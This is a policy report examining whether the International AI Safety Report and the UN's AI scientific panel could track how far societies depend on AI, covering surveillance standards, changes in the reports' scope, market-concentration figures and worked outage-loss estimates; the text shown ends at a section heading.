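# Can international scientific assessments of AI monitor society's dependence on it?

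## What an assessment does and what a monitor must do

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code and operating a computer. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* on AI of July 2026, and hospitals, schools, software firms and governments are building the same systems into their ordinary work. Two international groups of experts regularly review the research on this technology and tell governments what researchers know. One, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a series that began in 2024. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Reviewing evidence and watching a condition change are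 different kinds of work, so it is a separate question whether either group could also track how far societies have come to depend on AI.

### Systemic dependence

Systemic dependence means that many organisations or people could not keep doing essential work if AI systems failed or changed, or if suppliers withdrew them.

A hospital might use three AI products from different vendors. One writes up patient records from doctors' dictation, another answers nurses' questions about those records, and the third assigns shifts and books operating theatres. All three could rely on the same underlying model. If that model went down, staff couldn't look up a patient's allergies or find out who was on shift. The developer might also retire the model, or update it so that it summarises drug histories a little differently, a change that no one at the hospital chose and perhaps no one would notice.

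If only one hospital is in that position, the problem is confined to that hospital. The dependence becomes systemic when most hospitals in a region are in the same position, along with the ambulance service and pharmacies they deal with. Even a hospital that runs everything through AI does not depend on it in this sense if it can go back to paper for a week and has practised doing so. A count of users, like the billion above, therefore measures how far AI has spread but not what would happen if it stopped.

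The most familiar form of dependence is reliance on a few suppliers. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms supply most of a market. It can produce a single point of failure, a component such as a model, cloud provider or chip maker whose failure stops many others at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) notes that if organisations across sectors such as finance and healthcare all rely on a few general-purpose systems, a bug or vulnerability in one system could disrupt them simultaneously.

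People can also lose the skill to work without AI. In the hospital, the clerk who used to build the rota by hand retires, and the successor has never built one. The paper procedure is still on file, but it works only if staff know how to carry it out. A second supplier would protect the hospital from an outage, but not from this loss of skill. The evidence is still early, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the latest edition of the Safety Report, find signs that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

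Then there is the reliance of whole countries on foreign systems. The UN Panel's members write in the United Nations report that most member states depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". A country might have five competing suppliers and still be exposed, if all five answer to the same foreign government. Models that anyone can download soften this form of dependence, as the Panel points out, because the developer cannot later revoke access and sensitive data can stay at home. (The country still needs the computers and the people to run them.)

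Systemic dependence differs from systemic risk, a term with two official meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from widespread deployment of general-purpose AI across society and the economy, although the list of these risks changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The EU AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Dependence is a condition that can last for years without hurting anyone, but it largely determines how bad a failure will be.

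### How a scientific assessment works

A scientific assessment is a review in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows, how certain the findings are and what is missing. The best-known assessments are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Its volunteer authors take several years to review the published research for each report. They attach standard terms such as "high confidence" to their findings to show how settled each one is.

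The Safety Report follows the same broad pattern for general-purpose AI. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The British technology ministry, DSIT (2024), published an interim edition in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

For the 2026 edition, a team of more than 30 writers drew on evidence published before December 2025 and sent early drafts to outside specialists. A combined draft then went to a group of senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate. They had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

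This process produces a judgement about a body of studies. On cyberattacks, for instance, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but judge it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such help. They also distinguish risks with robust real-world evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks for which researchers have only laboratory studies, modelling exercises or theory.

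The UN Panel is newer and covers more subjects, from health and education to human rights. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 for a three-year term, according to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel. The July report was a first instalment, and United Nations (2026) promises a comprehensive report in 2027.

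A vetted review of a large and contested literature is very useful to a ministry without AI specialists. But an assessment has the same gaps as the research it reviews. The UN Panel's members acknowledge in the United Nations report that studies of AI's effects cluster in high-income, English-language settings, and that the economic studies focus more on large firms and formal work. If nobody has studied whether hospitals in Lagos or Lima could run without their AI, the experts can only report that the evidence is missing.

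### How a monitor works

A monitor is a body or system that repeatedly measures the same indicators and reports changes to someone who can act on them. An indicator is a quantity defined in advance and measured the same way each time.

Public health offers a well-developed model. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define public-health surveillance as "the ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of health data", and require in addition that the data reach those who need to know and connect to prevention and control. Hall, Correa and colleagues, in *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance*, re-examined that wording for the agency in 2012 and saw no need to change it. They break the work into six steps: planning the system, collecting data, analysing them, interpreting the results, communicating them, and applying them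 in health programmes. The International Health Regulations, the binding international rules on the spread of disease, contain a similar definition. Their text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), also requires that the information go out in good time. (WHO is the World Health Organization.)

An assessment covers the middle of those six steps. Its experts analyse and interpret data that other people collected, usually for other purposes, and they communicate the results. They run no programme in which they could apply those results.

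Under Hall and colleagues' broad reading of the definition, an annual assessment could count as surveillance if its authors tracked the same quantities in every edition and sent the results to people with the power to respond. A surveillance system may use data gathered for another reason, as health agencies do with the census. It may take periodic snapshots, even at irregular intervals, and it may track a condition for which no public-health intervention exists yet.

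The UN already claims part of this role for its Panel. The United Nations' *FAQ* calls the Panel "an early-warning system and evidence engine", but another answer describes its work as synthesising and analysing existing research. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. WHO's *Surveillance in emergencies* explains that early warning of an outbreak comes from surveillance data, which health workers collect continuously. Studies are usually published well after the events they describe, and reviews of those studies appear later still.

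The comparison with disease is imperfect. A patient with measles has a rash and a positive test, but a hospital that has lost the ability to work without AI appears to function normally until the AI is unavailable. Hall and colleagues recognise the general problem that surveillance can fail when a substantial threat may exist but nobody knows what to measure.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that want to act on AI face what the Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. In the 2025 edition, Bengio explains that measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for firm evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance if AI capabilities leap suddenly.

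Dependence mostly grows gradually, which makes the dilemma worse. Each purchase of an AI tool can be sensible by itself, so nobody ever has to decide whether a hospital should become unable to work without AI.

Slow change is also hard to detect in any single study. Suppose the share of hospital staff who can do their jobs unaided falls by three percentage points a year, and a survey of them has a margin of error of five points either way. An expert comparing two surveys taken a year apart could not distinguish the fall from noise, and would be right to report no clear change. After five years the fall is fifteen points, which is large enough to detect if someone asked the same question at the start. If nobody did, there is no baseline, and by then there may be few hospitals without AI left for comparison.

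Meanwhile, dependence becomes more expensive to reverse. In the first year the hospital can cancel a subscription, but by the fifth it has to hire schedulers, retrain nurses and rebuild a records office. The evidence grows stronger as reversal becomes less feasible, and a large failure would be the most persuasive evidence.

The UN Panel's members concede in the United Nations report that current research is poorly suited to this problem, because existing evidence on AI's effects on individuals and society captures snapshots "but not the cumulative trajectory". Measurement is a partial solution because it doesn't commit anyone to a policy. A government could start measuring dependence in 2027 and decide in 2030 whether the results justify a rule. Bengio similarly notes that some early-warning systems trigger specific safety measures only when new evidence of a risk appears.

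### Five requirements

This report uses five requirements as a working test of whether a body can monitor systemic dependence. They draw on the public-health definitions, but no agency has issued them in this form.

1. The body has fixed indicators. One might be the share of hospitals that could run safely for three days without their AI systems. If the meaning of "safely" shifts between rounds, a change in the figure tells nobody anything.

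2. It has access to the data. Much of the relevant information sits with AI developers and cloud providers, or with customers who see only their own contracts. The UN Panel's members argue in the United Nations report that AI's economic and social effects will stay hard to measure unless developers give national statistical systems more access.

3. It reports at an interval shorter than the time in which harm becomes hard to undo. No single interval fits every case. Hall and colleagues note that lethal infections demand rapid reporting while chronic diseases allow more time, and the forms of AI dependence differ in the same way. An annual figure might catch the erosion of a skill. It would be useless in an outage, which does its damage in hours.

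4. It has a view across sectors and countries. A hospital and a bank can each believe that they have a sound backup, and only someone who sees both will notice that the two backups run on the same model. Disease surveillance has met this problem too: a system that covers a single disease cannot show how that disease relates to others.

5. It has a named recipient who can act. Under the International Health Regulations, as the text from WHO sets out, every country designates a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at all times and that passes information to the relevant parts of government. A finding for "policymakers" in general leaves each of them free to assume that someone else will deal with it.

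A monitor can pass this test without a complete count. Hall and colleagues point out that disease-reporting systems rarely capture every case. These systems try to capture a consistent proportion, and where national data are missing, a small set of "sentinel" clinics can be enough to reveal a trend. To monitor dependence on AI, it might be enough for a few hundred hospitals, banks and tax offices to answer the same questions every quarter.

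## Setting the scope: what the Safety Report counts as systemic risk

Finding out whether dependence on AI has grown requires assessing it repeatedly. The first two editions of the Safety Report each had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, the subjects closest to systemic dependence, but the 2026 edition does not. This is partly because of the instructions that governments gave at the start.

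### What governments asked for in 2023

The governments that met at Bletchley Park agreed to support a review of research on frontier AI, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the review and promised a secretariat. His team would summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", identify where more was needed, and make no policy recommendations. The review was also to have a "narrowly defined scope" and complement the work of bodies such as the United Nations.

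The rule against new material seriously limits a team trying to monitor society's dependence on AI. When the research has a gap, the team can't survey hospitals, for example, and has to wait for someone else to do so.

The rule against recommendations matters less than it might seem. National statistics offices don't recommend policies either, and their unemployment figures still move governments.

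The governments wanted the review to continue, and they asked for a shared understanding that experts would maintain as AI capabilities increased. But they wanted it to track the most advanced AI, and society often depends on much less advanced systems. A hospital may run its records on a cheap, two-year-old model that experts on frontier AI have no reason to study. If every hospital in the country uses that model, its retirement could do more damage than the loss of the most advanced system on the market.

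### The chair's control over the scope

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) then set out detailed rules in February 2024. The government said it had drawn on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Under these rules, the chair has the final say on the scope, who joins the writing group, and the wording of the published text.

The governments have an advisory role. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice while a report is being written and comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The contents page of the interim report of May 2024 lists a page of "Differing views", but those of the two full reports list nothing similar.

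The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, share a secretariat that handles the administrative work, including recruiting the writers and collecting the panel's comments. The British government pays for much of this and owns the copyright, which raises the question of the scientists' independence. In the foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the government for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence".

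That independence is valuable for a subject like market concentration. A government whose companies dominate the market might prefer a report without a section on their dominance, but under these rules it has no veto. The same rules don't guarantee continuity, because one person can drop a subject between editions and nobody can insist on keeping it. A statistics office that stopped publishing inconvenient figures would at least have to explain why to the people who use them.

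The rules of 2024 also pull against the terms of 2023. They ask for reports that aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of whichever AI systems are in scope. General-purpose AI stayed in scope in 2026 while several of its risks dropped out, which is hard to reconcile with that rule as it stood. (The government wrote the rules for the first report and intended to revise them before later ones.)

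The number of contributors grew from 75 experts for the interim report to 96 for the first full report and more than 100 for the second. The panel for the 2025 edition included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition. Most of the models that other countries rely on come from American companies, so the US government's participation would be especially useful for monitoring dependence.

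Eighteen companies commented on the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A section on concentration would have to discuss these five. Their comments are not evidence that they influenced the scope, and the writers decide which comments to use. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk next to every reference that comes from a for-profit AI company, or whose authors mostly work for one, so that readers can allow for the source.

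### Three lists of systemic risks

The table lists the sections under the heading "Systemic risks" in each edition. The page counts come from the contents pages and are only a rough guide, since the layouts differ.

| Edition | Sections under "Systemic risks" | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | about 9 pages |
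| First full report, January 2025 | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | about 39 pages |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Labour market; human autonomy | about 12 pages |

The list of systemic risks barely changed between the first two editions, and the team had room to expand each subject. The 2026 edition keeps only one of the six sections, on the labour market, and adds one on human autonomy, which covers critical thinking, over-reliance on AI output, and emotional attachment to chatbots.

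In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, after "extensive consultation". He doesn't say who took part. He says they chose the narrower scope because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because it lets the report complement the UN Panel, which looks at the wider effects of AI.

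In a footnote in the same edition describing the change, Bengio and colleagues write that the 2025 report also dealt with issues "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The list omits market concentration and the global research divide. The words "such as" make the footnote accurate, but a reader who relied on it would not learn that the section on single points of failure had been removed.

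A foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, could give the opposite impression. He writes that the report reviews impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power". The report has sections on the first two but not on concentration of power, although other chapters cover some of that topic.

### What remains on dependence in the 2026 edition

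The most important remnant is a short passage in section 3.1, a chapter on why AI risks are difficult to manage. Under a heading about how reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure, Bengio and colleagues repeat the 2025 edition's warning that one fault could disrupt several sectors at once. They also use the phrase "systemic dependencies" in the introduction to that part of the chapter.

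They add that models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore share weaknesses, so a count of suppliers may understate the problem. A hospital that keeps a second supplier in reserve is well protected if the first one goes bankrupt, but may be poorly protected against an input that confuses both models.

Repairs are also difficult, because changing a model already in use disrupts the work of everyone who uses it. And the range of uses makes it hard for developers and regulators to know everything a given model supports. This is the central difficulty for a monitor, because nobody can measure what would stop if a model failed without knowing where it is used.

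The passage's only figures cover where models are developed. Of the "notable" models that the research organisation Epoch AI counted for 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These shares would be the same however much hospitals used the models, so they can't serve as an indicator of dependence.

Section 1.1, on how developers build general-purpose AI, partly covers the supply side. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most would-be competitors out. The Safety Report also describes two trends that could bring in more suppliers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is far cheaper than starting from scratch. Developers have also begun to spread training across several data centres, so fewer projects need one enormous facility. But distillation requires a stronger model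 to learn from, as the report notes, so many of the new suppliers will still depend on the old ones for their next improvement.

The third relevant section is 3.5, on societal resilience, which has no equivalent in the earlier editions' tables of contents. It defines resilience as a society's ability to resist shocks, keep essential functions going while they last, recover, and adapt afterwards. That is very close to asking whether a hospital could carry on without its AI. The section's best example, which doesn't involve AI, is Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work, a problem that an inspection of the airports alone would have missed.

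However, the section is mostly about attacks. Its table of protective measures has rows for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for fake media and manipulation. A final row, for general measures, includes keeping humans involved so that critical functions survive when AI systems fail. The table has no row for a supplier that withdraws its model or a cloud provider that goes down. On critical infrastructure, the section reproduces a World Economic Forum survey in which 409 people from 57 countries gave their own view of how well prepared they were for cyberattacks.

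Bengio and colleagues write that evidence is particularly sparse on risks from the interaction of AI with financial, educational and healthcare systems. They add that data on a society's baseline characteristics and preparedness would help in designing protective measures, and that developers, infrastructure operators and public authorities need legal routes for sharing data. These are some of the things a monitor would need, though they may not build one themselves.

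The glossary has an entry for "passive loss of control", in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for important functions. It also defines systemic risks differently from the introduction, as risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". A health service whose staff have forgotten how to work on paper clearly fits that definition. Yet the report concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities. This focus is compatible with the glossary's definition, since more capable systems will change organisations more, but it is a poor way to find the risks that the definition covers.

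Single points of failure had their own section as a risk in 2025, but in 2026 they are one of ten reasons why risks are hard to manage. This matters in practice because every section of the risk chapter ends with an account of recent changes, gaps in the evidence and possible remedies. Section 3.1, where single points of failure now appear, has only a general update. The update's one sentence on dependence is that wider adoption "has expanded the potential points of failure", and it gives no figure for the increase.

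### The case for the narrower report, and its cost

There are good reasons for the change. The mandate called for a narrow scope from the beginning, so the broad editions of 2024 and 2025 arguably departed from it. Expert time is also limited, and few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities during a safety test, whereas economists and engineers already know how to study market shares and electricity use. The 2026 edition also has new features that took effort, including forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and OECD scenarios for 2030, and a team that tried to cover everything might have done all of it less well.

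The argument that the UN Panel would cover what the Safety Report dropped is weaker. The Panel had been formally established but had no members when the 2026 Safety Report stopped taking evidence in December 2025. Its first report appeared on 1 July 2026, five months after the Safety Report had narrowed. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the Panel report's seven domains. One domain title includes the environment, and another includes human rights, which would naturally include privacy. None of the titles mentions market concentration or dependence, though "economic implications" and "security, systems and environmental implications" are broad enough to include both. Two of the domains cover the economy and individual autonomy, which the Safety Report kept.

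The two bodies would probably have divided the topics differently if they had started from the question of dependence. Both cover work and autonomy, while the Safety Report no longer has a named section on concentration and the UN does not yet have a named domain for it. This is fixable, and few people would need persuading, because Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other.

The frontier test also doesn't fully explain which subjects the report kept. The report covers emotional attachment to companion chatbots, but that attachment doesn't require a frontier model, and the apps already have tens of millions of users. If that subject qualifies because people are adopting the apps quickly and researchers know little about the effects, then reliance on shared models in hospitals and banks qualifies for the same reasons.

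The 2026 Safety Report says in its conclusion that regular assessment "allows for changes to be tracked over time". This is true of the subjects the series has kept. The labour section, for example, reports that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% in about half a year. Changes in single points of failure are harder to track, because the series covered them in full only twice, eight months apart, and then gave them two paragraphs.

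This deserves only limited weight, because a section heading is not an indicator. The earlier editions didn't have to repeat the same measures, and between them the "global AI divide" narrowed to a divide in research and development. In 2026, however, experts lost a regular occasion to review new research on concentration and record what had changed. That loss is reasonable for an assessment but a serious problem for a monitor, since a gap of even one edition may fall in the year when the change happens. One page of repeated figures at the back would have kept the record going with little extra work, provided that someone else collected the figures.

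### A critique from system safety

A week after the 2025 edition appeared, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raised a more basic objection to its scope. The policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, an engineering discipline with decades of experience of accidents involving software. The discipline's leading figure, Nancy Leveson, teaches that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, their instructions and the organisation around them. On this view, it makes no sense to call a model safe without saying where and how people use it.

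Dobbe accuses the 2025 edition of confusing safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended. But accidents can happen even when every component works perfectly. For example, if someone uses a facial recognition system to persecute a minority, the system does harm because it is accurate. A system can also be safe even though one of its parts often fails. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

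The aviation example applies to dependence almost unchanged. The pilot's ability to cope without a correct forecast protects the passengers. Likewise, no test of the hospital's model can show whether the nurses could manage without it. Improving the model may even make matters worse. A model that fails every month gives staff regular practice with the paper procedure, but if it fails only once in five years, hardly anyone on duty will have used the procedure before.

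Dobbe also complains that the 2025 edition presents its risks without discussing "how complete these lists are" or how the contributors chose them. That complaint looks prescient now that a subject has lost its section in 2026 with so little explanation. Another complaint concerns products built on general models. When an organisation buys such a product, the people who write the software are far removed from those who understand the organisation's work, and Dobbe argues that the latter lose control over systems they can't do without.

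The brief ends by claiming that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and advising readers to prefer simpler tools where lives are at stake. That goes further than its argument supports. If safety belongs to the whole system, a hospital with good fallback procedures might use a general-purpose model safely, just as an airline uses imperfect forecasts. Dobbe calls the brief a quick response and does not claim that it is comprehensive. It offers no measurements, so a monitor that followed its argument would examine hospitals as well as models but would still have to work out what to count.

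The 2026 edition can be read as a partial reply. The 2025 glossary defined safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, whereas the new one defines it as an AI system being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction. The glossary also adds an entry for systems-theoretic process analysis, a method from Leveson's school that looks for the causes of accidents in the interactions between technical parts, people and their surroundings. The chapter formerly called "Technical approaches to risk management" is now "Risk management", and it contains the section on resilience. There Bengio and colleagues write that risks come from a model's interaction with people and institutions as well as from the model itself.

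Some of this may have come about through the report's contributors. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with Dobbe on analysing hazards in AI systems, is a core writer. Other parts of the critique had less effect. The glossary still describes an AI system as models plus components such as a chat interface, and leaves out the user. The series has moved closer to Dobbe's approach to safety, while its list of systemic risks has become shorter.

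### Who will set the next scope

When the first full report came out, the UK government (2025) said it would provide the secretariat until countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home, and confirmed Bengio as chair for 2025. The secretariat was still at the UK AI Security Institute for the 2026 edition, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The conclusion of that edition does not give a date or list of subjects for a third edition.

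A move to a permanent host would be a natural time to reconsider the report's scope. The new hosts could require every edition to cover certain subjects using the same measures. They would then have to choose those measures, which is harder than it sounds for concentration.

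## Measuring concentration and single points of failure

The January 2025 Safety Report gives either body's fullest account of how reliance on a few AI suppliers could lead to a widespread failure. Its argument has several steps, and most of the figures the UN Panel has published since then concern only the starting point, the small number of suppliers.

### The argument of the 2025 edition

The argument starts with the high cost of entry. Bengio attributes this mainly to computing resources, scarce experts and large datasets, many of which established companies already own. In a chart of estimates, training costs range from about $930 for the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, to $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023.

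Developers that can pay this much benefit from their size. Answering one more query costs them very little, so their average cost per user falls as they gain users. The users' conversations also supply data for training the next model. A smaller rival has to recover its development costs from fewer customers. If it succeeds anyway, a larger company may buy it. Bengio warns that support for small firms can simply make them more attractive to buy.

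Because there are few suppliers, organisations in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity end up building on the same models, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. Bengio gives the example of a security flaw in a dominant model that exposes both banks and government agencies to attack.

The interim report of May 2024 had raised a related concern that banks may make similar choices if they rely on similar AI systems. If a hundred banks' models all recommend selling the same bonds on the same morning, the price will collapse even if every model is working as its developers intended.

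The evidence for the steps is uneven. The economics of entry is familiar from other industries with high fixed costs. The section has no figures on adoption by critical sectors. Its two charts show training costs and the cloud market, not how many hospitals or banks use a given model. The simultaneous failures are scenarios that researchers have proposed.

Bengio acknowledges that there is "little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure" in AI and no established method for modelling their impact. Without such a method, safeguards may be incomplete or protect the wrong things. The remedies he mentions, such as technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, are mostly meant to make individual models fail less often. They would help, but a government that adopted them all still wouldn't know what would stop working if a model failed.

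### The UN Panel's figures and their sources

The UN Panel's July 2026 report has newer numbers in a passage on how few organisations have trained leading models. These numbers come from earlier publications, whose caveats matter for turning them into indicators.

According to the United Nations report, one company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps in the supply chain. They include ASML of the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, which designs AI chips. At other steps, the three largest firms together hold over 60%. These steps include high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), cloud computing, and the supply of models through an API (the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model).

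The Panel's source is *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the competition committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. Its table shows the same three companies above 80%. Below the table, Jackson and Hogg warn that the OECD has not worked out the boundaries of each market, which a competition authority would do, so the shares may not describe real economic markets.

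Nvidia's share shows why the warning matters. Jackson and Hogg's figure covers graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip, while the Panel's members apply it to AI chips in general. Google and Amazon also design AI chips of other types. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, includes these chips and puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60%. (This is a share of installed capacity and not of sales, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

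The figure for models supplied through an API is harder to trace. Jackson and Hogg's table lists memory, cloud computing and chip-design software as the three segments in which the top three firms hold over 60%. It does not list models, and Jackson and Hogg put model development outside the scope of their paper. The Panel cites no other source. This is unfortunate, because of all the supply-chain figures, this one comes closest to what hospitals and banks use.

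The cloud figure has a clear source, but it covers cloud computing of every kind, including film streaming and payroll. It is also hard to compare across editions. The 2025 Safety Report put the share of the same three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at 67%. A reader who compares this with "over 60%" can't tell whether concentration has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

For computing power, the Panel's members report that 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. The split comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and other public records for large AI systems. The Panel's executive summary calls the clusters "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers", which overstates the dataset's coverage. The researchers estimate that it covers only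 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, though they think the national shares are broadly representative.

The data end in early 2025, more than a year before the Panel published them, and the performance of leading systems had been doubling every nine months. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a computer's location does not determine who uses it, since many of these systems are available remotely. If a hospital in Nairobi runs its records on a data centre in Virginia, the computing power counts as American, and the figures don't show that a Kenyan hospital depends on it.

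The last figure is that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from private firms. It matches Stanford HAI's count of 87 out of 95 models, which uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Models qualify for reasons such as technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation, and Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. The Panel's members cite the same publication for national totals of 59 American and 35 Chinese models, but Stanford HAI's own counts are 50 and 30. Epoch AI keeps adding models to the list, which may explain the difference. A monitor would need to set a date for each count and publish any revisions.

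The 91% also doesn't measure concentration, because it would be the same if 87 companies had released one model each. In fact, OpenAI released 19 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. These counts are more useful, but they give a model with ten users the same weight as one with ten million.

These figures describe supply or location, and none measures dependence. The shares for cloud computing and for models come closest, because they reflect what customers buy. But two hospitals could spend the same amount on AI even if one could stop using it tomorrow and the other would have to close its operating theatres without it.

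### What an outage would cost

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. Suppose three providers supply all the AI that a country uses at work, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is then 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, which indicates a very concentrated market.

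If a provider fails, the loss depends on its share and on how well its customers can manage without it:

*work lost = share of AI-assisted work that runs on the failed provider × part of that work that cannot continue*

The table applies this to a well-prepared country, where 10% of the affected work has to stop, and a badly prepared one, where 80% does. In the last row, the two largest providers rent computers from the same cloud company, and the cloud fails.

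| What fails | Index | Work lost if 10% cannot continue | Work lost if 80% cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest provider (20%) | 3,800 | 2% | 16% |
| Largest provider (50%) | 3,800 | 5% | 40% |
| Cloud shared by the two largest (80%) | 3,800 | 8% | 64% |

The loss varies from 2% to 64% while the index stays at 3,800. Preparation matters more here than the provider's size. The badly prepared country loses three times as much work when its smallest provider fails as the well-prepared country does when its largest fails.

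The index can even improve while the danger grows. Suppose new competitors enter until five providers have 20% each. The index falls to 2,000, a change a competition authority would rightly welcome. But if all five use the same cloud, a failure of that cloud would stop 80% of the work in the badly prepared country, up from 64%.

Concentration still matters, because a provider's share sets an upper limit on the direct damage from its failure. With a hundred equal and independent providers, the failure of any one could stop at most 1% of the work, however badly prepared its customers were. The index is also a reasonable measure of firms' market power, which is what it was designed for.

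The calculation also gives all work the same weight, so an hour of advertising copy counts as much as an hour in intensive care. If the largest provider's customers mostly draft advertisements and the smallest provider's customers are hospitals, a regulator that supervised only the largest would be supervising the wrong company. The calculation assumes that every provider's customers are equally prepared, and it leaves out knock-on effects, such as the disruption to a hospital that can keep working on paper but relies on a pharmacy that can't. A realistic estimate would have to include all of this, and would need data that neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel's report contains.

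### The missing indicators

One missing indicator is substitution time, or how long an organisation needs to get the same work done to the same standard with another model. Suppose the largest provider in the example is down for 30 days in the badly prepared country. If its customers can switch in two days, the country loses 40% of its AI-assisted work for two days. If they can't switch at all, it loses that share for all 30 days, which is fifteen times as much lost work. A contract with a second supplier is only weak evidence that substitution time is short. A timed drill in which the hospital actually switches would be better evidence.

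Measuring how much of the work cannot continue, 10% or 80% in the example, requires an indicator of working fallbacks. A survey could ask organisations whether they have a plan for working without AI, but most would probably say yes. It would be more informative to ask what share of AI-assisted tasks staff completed safely the last time they worked a shift without AI. That share also depends on how long the outage lasts. A ward can keep handwritten notes for an afternoon, but after a week staff would struggle to find a patient's allergies among the paper records. The indicator would therefore need fixed durations, such as one day, three days and thirty days.

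Shared lower-level suppliers, like the cloud in the last row of the table, are the hardest to observe from outside. The hospital knows which company sold it the records software. It may not know which model the software uses, and is even less likely to know whose computers run the model. Financial regulators already collect some information of this kind about banks' suppliers, but most sectors have nothing similar.

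Research on shared infrastructure covers suppliers much better than their customers. Jackson and Hogg describe several deals that link suppliers at different layers. For example, Amazon invested a further $4 billion in the AI developer Anthropic in 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its main partner for training models. OpenAI signed a $300 billion agreement for computing power with Oracle, a smaller cloud provider. These deals show which suppliers might fail together. To estimate the damage from such a failure, a monitor would also need to know which customers' work runs on which cloud, and whether the developers could move it elsewhere in time.

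A useful indicator would also record how quickly a supplier's failure would affect users. When a cloud provider goes down, the models running on it stop within minutes. If TSMC's factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and a shortage would develop over months as demand grew and equipment wore out. A halt at ASML would take even longer to affect a hospital. The Panel lists all these suppliers together, although a hospital could prepare for a cloud failure with a paper procedure and could do nothing useful about ASML.

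TSMC said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) use its manufacturing technology, a figure Jackson and Hogg cite. A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's chips with a rival's will therefore usually still depend on TSMC, so buying from different brands does little to spread the manufacturing risk.

### Models that make the same mistakes

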